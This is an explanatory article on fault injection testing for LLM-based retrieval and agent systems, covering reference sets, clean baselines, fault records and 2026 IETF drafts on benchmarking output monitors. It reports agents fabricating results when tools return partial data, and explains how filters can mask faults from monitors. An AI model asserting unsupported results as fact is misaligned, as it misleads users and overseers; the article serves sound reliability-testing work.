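# Fault injection testing of LLM-based systems: data sources, retrieval and model calls

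## What fault injection is and why LLM-based systems need their own version

Fault injection is a testing method in which engineers break part of a system on purpose and see how the rest responds. They might shut down one server in a group, feed a program a corrupted file, or make a database answer too late. Many such events are rare, depend on timing, or are too dangerous to wait for on a live service. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, justifies fault injection by noting that it makes these events controllable and repeatable.

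In the last two years, researchers have applied fault injection to systems built around large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these systems also use document stores, search services or databases, many of them run by outside companies, and any of these components can fail.

A hypothetical company policy assistant answers employees' questions about leave, expenses or equipment. It retrieves passages from a store of company documents, may also query a staff database, and writes an answer.

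### Fault, error and failure

Research on dependable computing distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which are synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never reach the user.

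Suppose someone deletes the hotel rules from the example assistant's document store. The deletion is a fault, and it stays dormant until an employee asks how much a hotel may cost. The search then returns passages without the limit, which is an error. If the assistant then states a wrong limit, the employee experiences a failure. If a second document repeats the limit, the answer may still be correct. Avižienis and colleagues call this unintentional redundancy, and they doubt that anyone can build a system entirely without it.

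Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because one component's failure is a fault for the next. When a staff database times out, its administrators see a failure, but for the assistant the timeout is a fault that may or may not cause a failure. In a test of the whole assistant, the boundary is the employee's screen, so a failure is a wrong or missing result on that screen, and a fault is a defect or disturbance in any component behind it.

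An explicit fault, such as a refused login, produces an error message. A silent fault returns data that looks plausible but is wrong or incomplete, though older literature sometimes uses "silent" for a system that delivers nothing. A transient fault may clear when the system repeats the call, while a persistent fault remains after any number of retries.

A test compares a clean run, in which the system does a task with nothing broken, to a faulted run of the same task. The system may never encounter a planned fault. For example, if a tester sets the staff database to time out but the assistant never queries it, the run tests nothing. A fault that the system does encounter is called a triggered fault. A triggered fault that causes no error at the stage the tester targeted is called an absorbed fault.

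### From circuit boards to chaos engineering

In the earliest, crude experiments of the 1970s, engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and observed the effect. By 1990 the practice had a methodology. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes to test whether their fault-tolerance mechanisms worked. Their scheme describes an experiment by its faults, its activations (the workload that runs during the test and gives the faults a chance to have an effect), its readouts (what the experimenters record) and its measures (what they compute from the readouts). For the invented policy assistant, the fault might be a deleted document, the activations a list of employee questions, the readouts the answers and logs, and the measure the share of questions answered correctly. A test needs suitable activations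 as well as faults, because deleting a hotel policy does no harm if none of the test questions are about hotels.

Software testers later applied the same idea without touching the hardware. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, passed combinations of valid and exceptional values to 233 standard operating-system functions on ten systems. One test passed a file opened for reading to a function that writes to files. Depending on the system, 42% to 63% of the functions had robustness problems.

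Kropp and colleagues could test on this scale because their pass rule, "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", was undemanding and required no description of what each function should return. But their automated tests could not find "Silent" failures, in which a call ends normally when it should have reported an error. "Silent" is a grade on the severity scale used to grade the results, which Koopman, Sung and colleagues had introduced in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*. Kropp and colleagues saw no way to look for these failures at scale without detailed information about every function.

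Netflix moved fault injection from the laboratory into live service. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) generalised this and similar practices into a method for building confidence that a distributed system can withstand turbulent conditions in production. The experimenter picks a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, called the steady state, and hypothesises that it will hold in both a control group and an experimental group. They then introduce a realistic disturbance into the experimental group and look for a difference between the two.

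Netflix defines its steady state by the number of users who start a video each second, which varies slowly and predictably over the day. Basiri and colleagues outline an experiment on the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers make every request to that service fail for a small group of users, leave another group alone, and compare how often the two groups start videos. Engineers don't have to specify what each internal service should do, because the measure reflects what users care about.

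Fault injection has only recently been applied to LLMs. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) described the field as largely unexplored and offered a research plan but no test results. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) then applied chaos engineering to agents, which are LLMs that choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. The faults it covers include network timeouts and rate limits, which are familiar from web services, as well as truncated responses and out-of-date cached data. With the last two, a call can appear to succeed but return misleading information.

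### One question through the system

Most systems that answer questions from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Beforehand, the software splits each document into passages, called chunks, and computes a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into five stages, of which the rewriter and the reranker are optional.

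Suppose an employee asks the invented policy assistant: "How many of my unused holiday days can I take into next year?"

| Stage | Receives | Returns | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | The question and standing instructions | A query better suited to searching | "annual leave carry-over limit" |
| Embedder | The rewritten query | A vector | A list of numbers |
| Retriever | The vector | The chunks whose vectors lie closest to it | Twenty chunks about various kinds of leave |
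| Reranker | The query and the retrieved chunks | The chunks in order of relevance, of which the top few go on | Five chunks, with the carry-over rule first |
| Generator | Standing instructions, the question and the remaining chunks | The answer | The rule: at most five days carry over |

Because the employee asked about "my" days, the generator, which is the LLM itself, needs the employee's leave record as well as the rule. It gets the record through a tool call. The developers have given it the name of each available tool and the arguments the tool accepts. The model has no direct connection to the staff database, so it writes a structured request for that employee's record, ordinary software runs the query, and the result is added to the text that the model processes next. In this invented case, the record shows an entitlement of 25 days and absences of ten, five and seven days. That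 leaves three days, which is within the limit, so the assistant answers "three".

Testers can inject a fault at each handover on this path. Naveed and colleagues built an injector that alters the input or output of a single stage while the pipeline runs, so the later stages react as they would to a real fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) did the equivalent for tool calls by routing each one through a layer that can raise an error or change the returned value.

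If the invented staff database drops the last row of the leave record, the query still succeeds and the record arrives in the proper format, but the seven-day absence is missing. The model computes ten unused days, applies the limit, and returns "five". For a colleague who really has eight days left, the same missing row doesn't change the answer, because the limit caps it at five either way.

### Where ordinary measures fall short

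No alarm would go off in that example, because the database was up, the call returned no error, and the employee got a prompt, well-written answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports the same problem in experiments. When a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Across four models, 6% to 26% of faulted runs ended in fabrication, meaning that the system asserted a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In an honest failure, the system instead admits that it cannot complete the task. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But even the model that fabricated least did so in 27% of its runs with partial data.

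A conventional program would also add up half a table without raising an error, but many other faults would stop it, such as a missing field or text in place of a number. An LLM accepts almost any text and produces fluent text in response, so far fewer faults stop it.

An agent can also produce a wrong result when no tool is broken. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. Both bookings go through, but together they exceed the budget. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools, traced many failures to services that were running but exposed only part of their data. Its cases are illustrative and don't provide a failure rate for tools in general, but an uptime monitor would have missed all of them.

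An agent's own remarks are a poor way to detect faults. Kraishan found that agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own.

Variation between runs also makes a fault's effect harder to isolate. In a classic experiment, the engineer runs the system with and without the fault and attributes any difference to the fault. But *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that LLM output can change between identical calls even under settings meant to prevent it. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks on six models. On average, agents scored 0.87 out of 1 for choosing the same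 tools in the same order and 0.69 for passing them the same arguments.

These differences also affect the outcome. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only one of the four injected faults had a clear effect on the end state. When a tool was removed, 39.9% of runs matched the clean one. Kraishan used a sampling setting that allows considerable randomness, and with a stricter one, clean runs would probably match more often. Even so, comparing one clean run with one faulted run provides very little evidence of a fault's effect.

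The model can also mask a fault completely. Naveed and colleagues describe an employee who asks a company chatbot what GDPR, the EU's data protection law, stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the model answers correctly from its training data. Of the pipeline runs in which they found a faulty stage, more than a third still ended in a correct answer. When the answer exists only in the company's documents, the model can be right only by chance. The invented policy assistant might say "five days" because five is a common limit elsewhere, and that answer would become wrong if the company changed its rule.

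If an agent cannot open one file but finds the same figures in another, it has worked around the fault as its developers would want. Recovery means reaching an acceptable result after a fault was triggered. The tester has to state beforehand which results are acceptable, because otherwise a lucky guess gets the same score as a valid workaround.

Netflix could rely on video starts because the number falls when customers cannot watch. The nearest equivalent for the invented policy assistant is answers sent per minute, which would stay level even if the staff database lost rows and the retriever missed documents. A useful steady state for such a system therefore has to include whether the answers are right, which is information that Kropp and colleagues managed to do without. The tester needs an oracle to decide whether a run was right. This can be a stored answer, a check of the final state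 of a database, or a judge. For the policy assistant, the oracle begins with 200 reference questions, and someone has to establish the right answers before the tester injects any faults.

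## Building the reference set and measuring the clean baseline

A reference set is a fixed list of questions or tasks with known right answers and, where possible, the evidence for them. Some teams call it a golden set.

### Collecting the questions

The most realistic questions are those that people have already asked. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, took real questions from two chatbots in use at the software company Pegasystems. For one chatbot, a domain expert removed irrelevant questions and corrected the chatbot's answers, which left 94 usable question-answer pairs. Correcting a draft is quicker than writing an answer, but an expert may overlook mistakes in a plausible draft.

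A new system has no logs, and users of an older one may never have asked about some of the documents. Questions to fill these gaps have to be written from the documents. Experts need a lot of time to do this. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) cites 12,000 hours of annotation for a single public benchmark. Many teams therefore have an LLM draft the questions and answers.

The evidence on such synthetic sets is mixed. Van Elburg and colleagues compared them with human-made sets on four document collections. The two kinds of set mostly led to the same choice of retriever settings, but often to different choices of generator model. The synthetic questions were also easier. They were less vague than real users' questions and often needed only the top-ranked chunk. A test built on questions that need only that chunk would miss a fault that loses all the others.

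Their generator used a simple prompt without any checks. Sharma and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, instead plan which topics, types of user and combinations of passages the questions should cover. On a collection of fictional company policies, every retrieval system they tried found all the evidence for 91% of the human-written questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. So synthetic questions needn't be easy. The existing question sets they examined had no questions on 31% to 59% of topic clusters, so a fault in documents in those clusters would have gone unnoticed.

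For the invented policy assistant, the tester takes as many of the 200 questions as possible from employees' real requests and has an LLM draft the rest from documents that nobody has asked about. A member of the personnel department checks all 200 questions.

### What to store with each question

Each question needs a correct answer, the passages that prove it, and a note on whether the collection contains the answer. Sharma and colleagues store evidence as exact quotations. Software accepts a quotation only if it occurs character for character in the source, and records where it starts and ends. These positions remain valid if someone later splits the document into chunks of a different size.

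An exact quotation can still be the wrong evidence, so Sharma and colleagues also had a strong model answer the generated questions using only the labelled evidence. It answered 70% to 97% of them correctly, depending on the collection. When they removed one of the labelled passages, the answer became wrong in only 49% to 67% of cases. A tester who deleted labelled passages from such a set would often see no damage and might wrongly conclude that the system is robust.

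For the holiday question in the invented example, losing the carry-over rule or the last row of the leave record changes the answer for one employee but not for another.

| | Employee with three unused days | Employee with eight unused days |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Three | Five, because of the limit |
| Likely answer without the carry-over rule | Three, still right | Eight, wrong |
| Likely answer without the last row of the leave record | Five, wrong | Five, still right |

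The tester should store both versions and note which piece of evidence decides each answer.

The set also needs questions that the assistant should not answer as they stand. Sharma and colleagues distinguish four kinds. If the documents don't contain the answer, the system should say so. If the question assumes something false, such as a bonus that doesn't exist, the system should correct the assumption. If the question leaves out a necessary detail or refers to something ambiguous, the system should ask for clarification. The researchers create each of these questions by making one change to an answerable one. They keep it only if one model confirms the defect and another fails to answer despite a strong attempt. The invented set has 170 answerable questions and 30 unanswerable ones.

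### Why the evidence labels matter

Without evidence labels, a tester can delete random chunks, but most of them will be irrelevant to the question. Naveed and colleagues use the labels to target the chunks that contain the evidence. Their retriever fault removes these chunks, and their reranker fault moves them just below the cut-off, so the system retrieves them but never passes them to the generator.

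The labels also help identify answers that come from the model's memory. If the answer is right but the evidence never reached the generator, retrieval didn't produce it. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common this could be by asking benchmark questions without providing any documents. GPT-5 correctly answered 50% of the questions in HotpotQA, 63% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 75% in QASC, three public sets meant to require several pieces of evidence.

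The possible gain from retrieval can be measured as accuracy with the right documents minus accuracy with none. For GPT-5 on QASC, the figures are 93% and 75%, a gain of 18 points. Losing retrieval entirely could therefore lower the score by only 18 points, as long as the model answers from memory instead of declining.

To filter out such questions, Liu and colleagues ask the model each one three times without documents and reject it if any response contains the right answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses a similar check but keeps only the questions that the model can answer from memory, to see whether misleading passages override those answers. The policy assistant's questions should depend on the documents, so the tester replaces any draft question that fails Liu and colleagues' check before settling on the 200.

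### Freezing the system along with the set

The stored answers are valid only for the documents they came from, so the tester keeps a copy of the document collection with the reference set. The tester also stores the search index, prompts, settings and model version there. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampering with retrieved passages, lists its software library versions, embedding model, hardware and the exact make-up of its corpus of 19,597 sentences and ten added passages. It also gives a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Teams that rent a model over the internet have no file to hash, but they can record the version name and date, and repeat some clean runs later to see if the behaviour has shifted.

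Freezing the documents matters even when average scores look stable. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) reports that enlarging a collection can change individual answers while barely changing average quality, with the model, prompt and retrieval settings held constant. Because answers also vary by chance, the study collects two independent responses per question for each version of the collection. It estimates the effect of the documents by subtracting the agreement between answers from different versions from the agreement between answers from the same version.

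Index search seems to add little variation. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that searches repeated five times with FAISS, a widely used vector search library, gave identical results for every type of index. If a frozen pipeline still gives varying answers, the model calls are the first place to look.

An agent that changes data also needs that data reset before each run. If the policy assistant books a day of leave in one run, the right answer to the holiday question changes for the next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of faults in tool results, therefore starts every run from the same state. The set of tasks should also be fixed before testing, so that tasks can't be chosen by their results. Kraishan froze a suite of 24 tasks before the first trial.

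### Deciding whether a run was right

Four kinds of oracle are in common use, and a single test can combine them.

| Oracle | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | Almost none | Rejects right answers in different words |
| Check of the final database state | Low per run, but someone has to build a test environment that can be reset | Misses false statements to the user |
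| LLM judge | At least one model call per answer | Gives different verdicts on the same answer |
| Human reviewers | Highest | Disagree on unclear cases |

Exact match works for short answers such as "five days", but two correct long answers are unlikely to be identical. In the sets that van Elburg and colleagues used, reference answers averaged four words in a public benchmark and 204 words in the Pegasystems sales set. Simple text matching can also misjudge refusals. *In RAG We Trust?* identifies them by a list of phrases that includes "unclear", so a correct answer that calls a side issue unclear could count as a refusal.

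A final-state check suits agents that book, order or delete things better than it suits an assistant that mostly answers questions. In Kraishan's experiment, runs with a corrupted tool result matched a clean run's end state almost as often as a second clean run did, even though agents often missed the corruption. According to Kraishan, this is because a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report to the user but does not change the data.

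LLM judges can grade long answers, but their grades vary when they repeat the task. For two models, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had its judge grade the same recorded runs three times. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 percentage points, about as large as those from running the agents again (0.70 and 1.21). Kaynar and colleagues found that judges are more consistent when they compare an answer with a stored one than when they classify an agent's behaviour.

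Human review is too slow for thousands of runs, so it mostly serves to check the faster oracles. In a study by He and colleagues, people reviewed 120 of the 1,191 faulted executions. Three reviewers worked independently, and a fourth decided whenever they were not unanimous.

For the policy assistant, software can extract amounts and numbers of days from the reply and grade them by exact match. An LLM judge compares longer answers with the stored answers, and the personnel department reviews a sample of its verdicts.

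### Measuring the clean system

The tester now runs the system several times without injecting any faults, because scores can vary between runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for twelve agent configurations, each run ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, was set to zero.

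Scores on single tasks vary more between runs than the totals do. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, two runs can have nearly the same success rate but different results on many individual tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. If a fault had been injected in the second run, it would have appeared to cause the 0.70 drop.

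Bjarnason and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent solves a task every time. If a task succeeds in *c* of *m* runs, the chance that *k* runs picked from those *m* all succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. For a task that succeeds in eight of ten runs, the chance that five picked runs all succeed is C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%. Pass^k is the average of this chance over all tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. A stronger agent solved 63.5% on average but only 49.1% in all five.

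An accidental experiment in *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system that ranks possible diagnoses of rare diseases, shows how easily this variation can be mistaken for an effect. The developers removed components that run after the ranking and so could not affect it, but the score on 624 patients still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points because every rerun called the ranking model again. Testers of other systems can do this deliberately by injecting a fault that cannot affect the score and recording how far the score shifts.

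How much clean runs vary depends heavily on the model. In Kraishan's study, two clean runs ended in the same state 84.4% of the time for the most consistent model and 41.7% of the time for the three least consistent.

### Injecting only where the clean system succeeds

Many testers then inject faults only into tasks that the clean system solves. He and colleagues inject a fault only if the same agent configuration has first solved the clean task. If it then fails, the fault is a much more likely cause than an inability to do the task. Kaynar and colleagues ran all their tasks on every model and reported all faulted runs, so the 19% recovery rate of their weakest model may partly reflect tasks it could not have done even without faults.

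Screening removes tasks, usually the hard ones first. For a fault that swaps the details of an ordered product, only 18 to 22 of He and colleagues' 30 cases remained, depending on the model. Two other fault types lost almost none. Hard tasks often involve more steps and leave less room for error, so faults may do more damage there, which a screened test cannot show. The remaining cases also differ between models, which makes comparisons unfair. He and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis on the cases that all configurations had solved. *Drift-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping tasks that at least two of three reference models can solve. Every system is then tested on the same list, though the list may include tasks that a particular system cannot do.

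Naveed and colleagues injected faults only where every stage had worked correctly in the original run, because a system can give the right answer even when one of its stages fails. This is stricter than checking only the final answer, and it requires labels for each stage.

The tester of the invented policy assistant runs all 200 questions five times without injecting faults. The assistant answers 160 of the 170 answerable questions correctly in every run, and these 160 form the set for fault injection. It gets each of the other ten wrong at least once, so a failure on one of them during injection would be weak evidence of the fault's effect.

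Some unreliable questions will still pass the screening. A question that the assistant gets right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing all five runs, and it will fail in about 10% of later runs even when no fault is injected. The tester should run the 160 selected questions again without faults and use those new runs as the baseline. The five screening runs can't be used because questions were selected only if they had no failures in those runs.

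The 30 unanswerable questions stay out of the injection set, but their clean results help predict how the assistant will respond when a passage is missing. If a fault removes the only passage with the answer, an answerable question becomes unanswerable. An assistant that invents answers to the 30 will probably invent one for that question too.

### Keeping the set current

Reference answers go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and found that 24% to 64% of the stored answers no longer matched in July 2025. Their automated lookup was only about 90% accurate, so the true shares may differ somewhat. Models lose points for being up to date. On one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer instead of the outdated stored one on 24% of these questions.

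Financial data age far faster. In *LiveSearch* (2026), the reference answers to 56 of 85 questions differed between 14 and 16 September 2026. Some values changed back. In a slightly larger set, four answers from the 14th were wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th.

A frozen collection prevents this within the test, since the assistant reads the same documents every time. But the live documents keep changing, so the test gradually stops matching the system in use. One remedy is to give each question an expiry date. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) offers a model for this, with labels for how long an answer should last and whether that interval is itself stable. When the company revises its travel policy, the tester can also use the evidence labels to list every question that relies on that policy and send only those to the expert.

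If developers tune the system until it passes the reference set, the set can also become a poor measure of how the system handles new questions. Naveed and colleagues kept 50 questions per source for development and 100 others for testing. The developers of the policy assistant should work with separate questions and see only overall results for the 200 reference questions.

If a reference set becomes public, or a provider trains on the text it receives, future models may learn the answers. Liu and colleagues address this by replacing the names of people, places and other entities consistently across the question, answer and documents. On HotpotQA, this cut the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly without documents from 50% to 1.4%. A company can do something similar with figures, for example by changing the carry-over limit from five days to four in a copy of its documents and updating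 the stored answers. If the assistant still applies a limit of five, it isn't using the document.

A question needs replacing when its answer has changed, when the model can answer it without the documents, or when developers have tuned the system to it. The revised set gets a new version number and a new round of clean runs, because the questions that qualify may no longer be the same 160.

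## Choosing the faults and writing them down so that a test can be repeated

The tester of the invented policy assistant has 160 questions that the system answers reliably when no faults are injected, and needs a list of faults to inject. That list limits what the test can find. If it contains only timeouts, the test won't show what happens when a row is missing.

### Where to look for faults

An organisation's own incident records are the obvious place to start, because every fault in them happened there, but they leave out problems that nobody noticed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The detailed analysis covered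 only high-severity incidents, of which 14.5% involved invalid model output. The rest were degraded performance and failed deployments. A tester who copied those proportions would inject few wrong answers, although monitors often miss these and users have to report them.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers only silent incidents, 22 of which occurred over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. In one case, a logging bug stored an error page in a cache, and the model turned the error text into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Even this collection omits any failure that nobody had noticed by the time Wu compiled it.

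Public bug reports add faults that other teams have encountered. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects into 34 types. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of the faults, and changes in other software packages caused 21.9%. Of 145 developers surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. However, the study excluded reports that nobody could reproduce, which probably removed many intermittent faults. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built the fault mix in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* from public reports, and they also warn that such reports over-represent persistent failures.

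The mix of bugs also depends on the project studied. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found that crashes made up 79% of the reports studied for LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, but 2% of those for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the retrieval layer, *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,463 bugs in 15 databases that store and search vectors. Incorrect behaviour, such as wrong or missing search results, accounted for 57.3% of the bugs, and crashes for 15.1%. A tester who only switches the vector database off would therefore miss the most common kind of bug.

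Published taxonomies save work, but they deliberately omit some faults. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error by pipeline stage and expressly excludes faults in the document collection. A tester using only this list would never delete a document or let one go out of date. Some of its entries, such as a wrong calculation in the answer, are outcomes to look for rather than faults to inject. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) covers the gateways that route requests to several model providers. None of its five entries covers the behaviour of the model itself, because Pandey and Singh found no case with good enough evidence.

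An LLM can suggest more faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by an LLM with rule-based ones in the OpenStack cloud software. It warns that the LLM may change several things at once. The tester should cut each suggestion down to a single change.

Going through the interfaces one by one requires no history at all. Chemical engineers do this in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each pipe in a plant and applies guide words such as "none", "more" and "part of" to the flow. In an LLM-based system, the handovers between components take the place of the pipes. Two handovers of the invented policy assistant might yield these faults:

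| Guide word | Chunks from the retriever | Leave record from the staff database |
|---|---|---|
| None | No chunks | No reply |
| Part of | The carry-over rule is missing | The last row is missing |
| More | One chunk appears five times | One absence appears twice |
| Other than | Chunks from last year's policy | Another employee's record |
| Late | Chunks arrive after 30 seconds | The record arrives after 30 seconds |

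This method finds faults that nobody has reported yet, but it doesn't show how likely they are, and it covers only the interfaces that the team has thought of. Wu describes a component that searched three locations for a file that the deployment process had put elsewhere, and then ran without its filter for five days. A diagram of data flows would probably not have prompted anyone to check where the file was.

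For the policy assistant, the tester draws up the interface table first, because it covers every known handover, then uses incidents and bug reports to decide which entries to keep. Data faults deserve a good share of the list, because in *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed on average 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests for each tool-execution fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each data-quality fault. The final list in this invented example has ten faults.

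### Defining a single fault

A fault described only as "the staff database fails" is too vague to repeat. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies a fault by the boundary where it is injected, the condition that activates it (such as a certain input or the third call), and the change to make. Iannillo and colleagues also specify how long the fault lasts and classify it as permanent, transient or intermittent (coming and going in bursts).

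Severity should describe what the injector does, for example "one row removed" or "one second's delay", because the damage is what the test measures. The same fault can do much more damage in one system than in another. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one model call by a second in two systems. A simple two-agent demonstration took about one second longer, but ChatDev, in which several agents write software together, took 48 seconds longer on average. They attribute this to a cascade through later calls. However, the median was 14 seconds, so a few slow runs raised the average, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the increase.

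A test can inject a fault into a chosen call every time or into any call with some probability. *ReliabilityBench* takes the second approach and draws a random number at each tool call. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that longer tasks then have more faults. If each call has a probability *p* of a fault, a task with *n* calls has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.2, that is 20% for a task with one call and 67% for one with five. A system might look fragile on long tasks only because those tasks had more faults.

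Random faults also need a recorded seed, the number that starts the random sequence. A repeat may differ even with the same seed. In Iannillo and colleagues' injector, the faults depend on the seed and on the calls the agent has made so far, so one extra call can shift all the later faults. The *Self-Healing* study derives a separate seed for each step from the task, the step number and other details, so that events at one step don't change the random draw at the next. Always injecting the fault into a named call avoids the problem.

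The point at which a fault starts matters when a task needs several calls. If the staff database starts dropping rows halfway through a run, the assistant may have one complete record and one incomplete one, and could notice the contradiction. If the fault is present from the start, the two records agree but are both wrong.

### A filled-in record

This record specifies one of the ten faults in the invented test.

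| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LEAVE-01, version 1 |
| Origin | Interface review, guide word "part of" |
| Layer | Data source |
| Target | The staff database's reply to a leave-record query |
| Injection point | Between the test copy of the database and the model |
| Change | Delete the last row; keep the format and the success code |
| Explicit or silent | Silent |
| Transient or persistent | Persistent: a repeated query returns the same shortened record |
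| Severity | One row per reply |
| Onset | First leave-record query of the run |
| Probability of firing | 1, so no seed |
| Other faults | None |
| Questions | The 20 of the 160 whose right answer depends on the last row |
| Runs | Five faulted and five new clean runs per question |
| Observation points | The record as the model receives it; the answer on the employee's screen |
| Proof of firing | Log entry with the time, the query and the deleted row |
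| Frozen parts | Reference set, documents, staff data, model version, prompts and settings; response cache off |
| Acceptable results | Agreed in writing before the first run |
| Removal | Switch off the injector, then check that a query returns every row |
| Stop rule | Stop if a request reaches a live system or spending passes the agreed limit |

The log entry shows whether the fault was triggered. *When Agentic Executions Fail* keeps these entries in a separate file, so anyone diagnosing the fault from the system's ordinary logs cannot see them. The cache has to be off because a stored answer from a run without the fault would hide it.

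### The 2026 Internet-Drafts

Two documents from August 2026 propose a common vocabulary and method for a related kind of test, which evaluates the system that monitors a language model's output rather than the model itself. The tester worsens the model's output at a known moment and measures whether the monitor raises an alarm, and how quickly. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines the terms, and its companion, *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), describes the procedure.

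The injection point is where the tester introduces the fault. The observation point is where the monitor reads requests and responses. It can be at the model, at the gateway in front of it, or around the whole application. The fault profile describes how the fault's strength changes over time. A step profile applies full strength at once, a ramp increases it steadily, and an intermittent profile switches between full strength and normal operation.

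Gaikwad defines a fault by the shift in output, such as a higher share of refusals, regardless of what caused the shift. Avižienis and colleagues would call such a shift an error or a failure. To repeat a test of the policy assistant, a tester also has to record the cause.

Gaikwad forbids comparing results from different observation points because output filters can hide part of a fault's effect. Suppose a fault raises the share of unsupported answers by 20 percentage points at the model, and a filter then blocks three quarters of the additional bad answers. A monitor at the gateway measures a rise of only 5 points. The drafts call this loss boundary masking and compute it as 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The gateway monitor may well raise the alarm later than one at the model, but it receives a much weaker signal, so the difference doesn't show which monitor is better. The monitor's settings, the deployment,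 the set of requests and the load must also match for two results to be comparable.

Several procedural rules in Gaikwad's second draft would also suit the policy assistant. The tester applies one fault at a time, runs at least twenty trials per condition, and treats any shift smaller than twice the normal standard deviation as indistinguishable from ordinary variation. During each trial, the tester measures the fault's actual strength and discards the trial if it differs from the planned strength by more than 10%. Afterwards, the tester removes the fault and waits until the readings return to normal.

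Both documents are individual drafts by a single independent author, not standards, and their file names lack the "ietf" label that marks a draft adopted by a working group. Gaikwad dated the methodology 11 August 2026, and it expires on 12 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its intended status is "informational". Neither draft reports test results. In a third draft, *LLM Incident Metrics Terminology* (2026), Gaikwad cautions that measures taken from real incidents aren't comparable between operators either.

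### Faults and attacks

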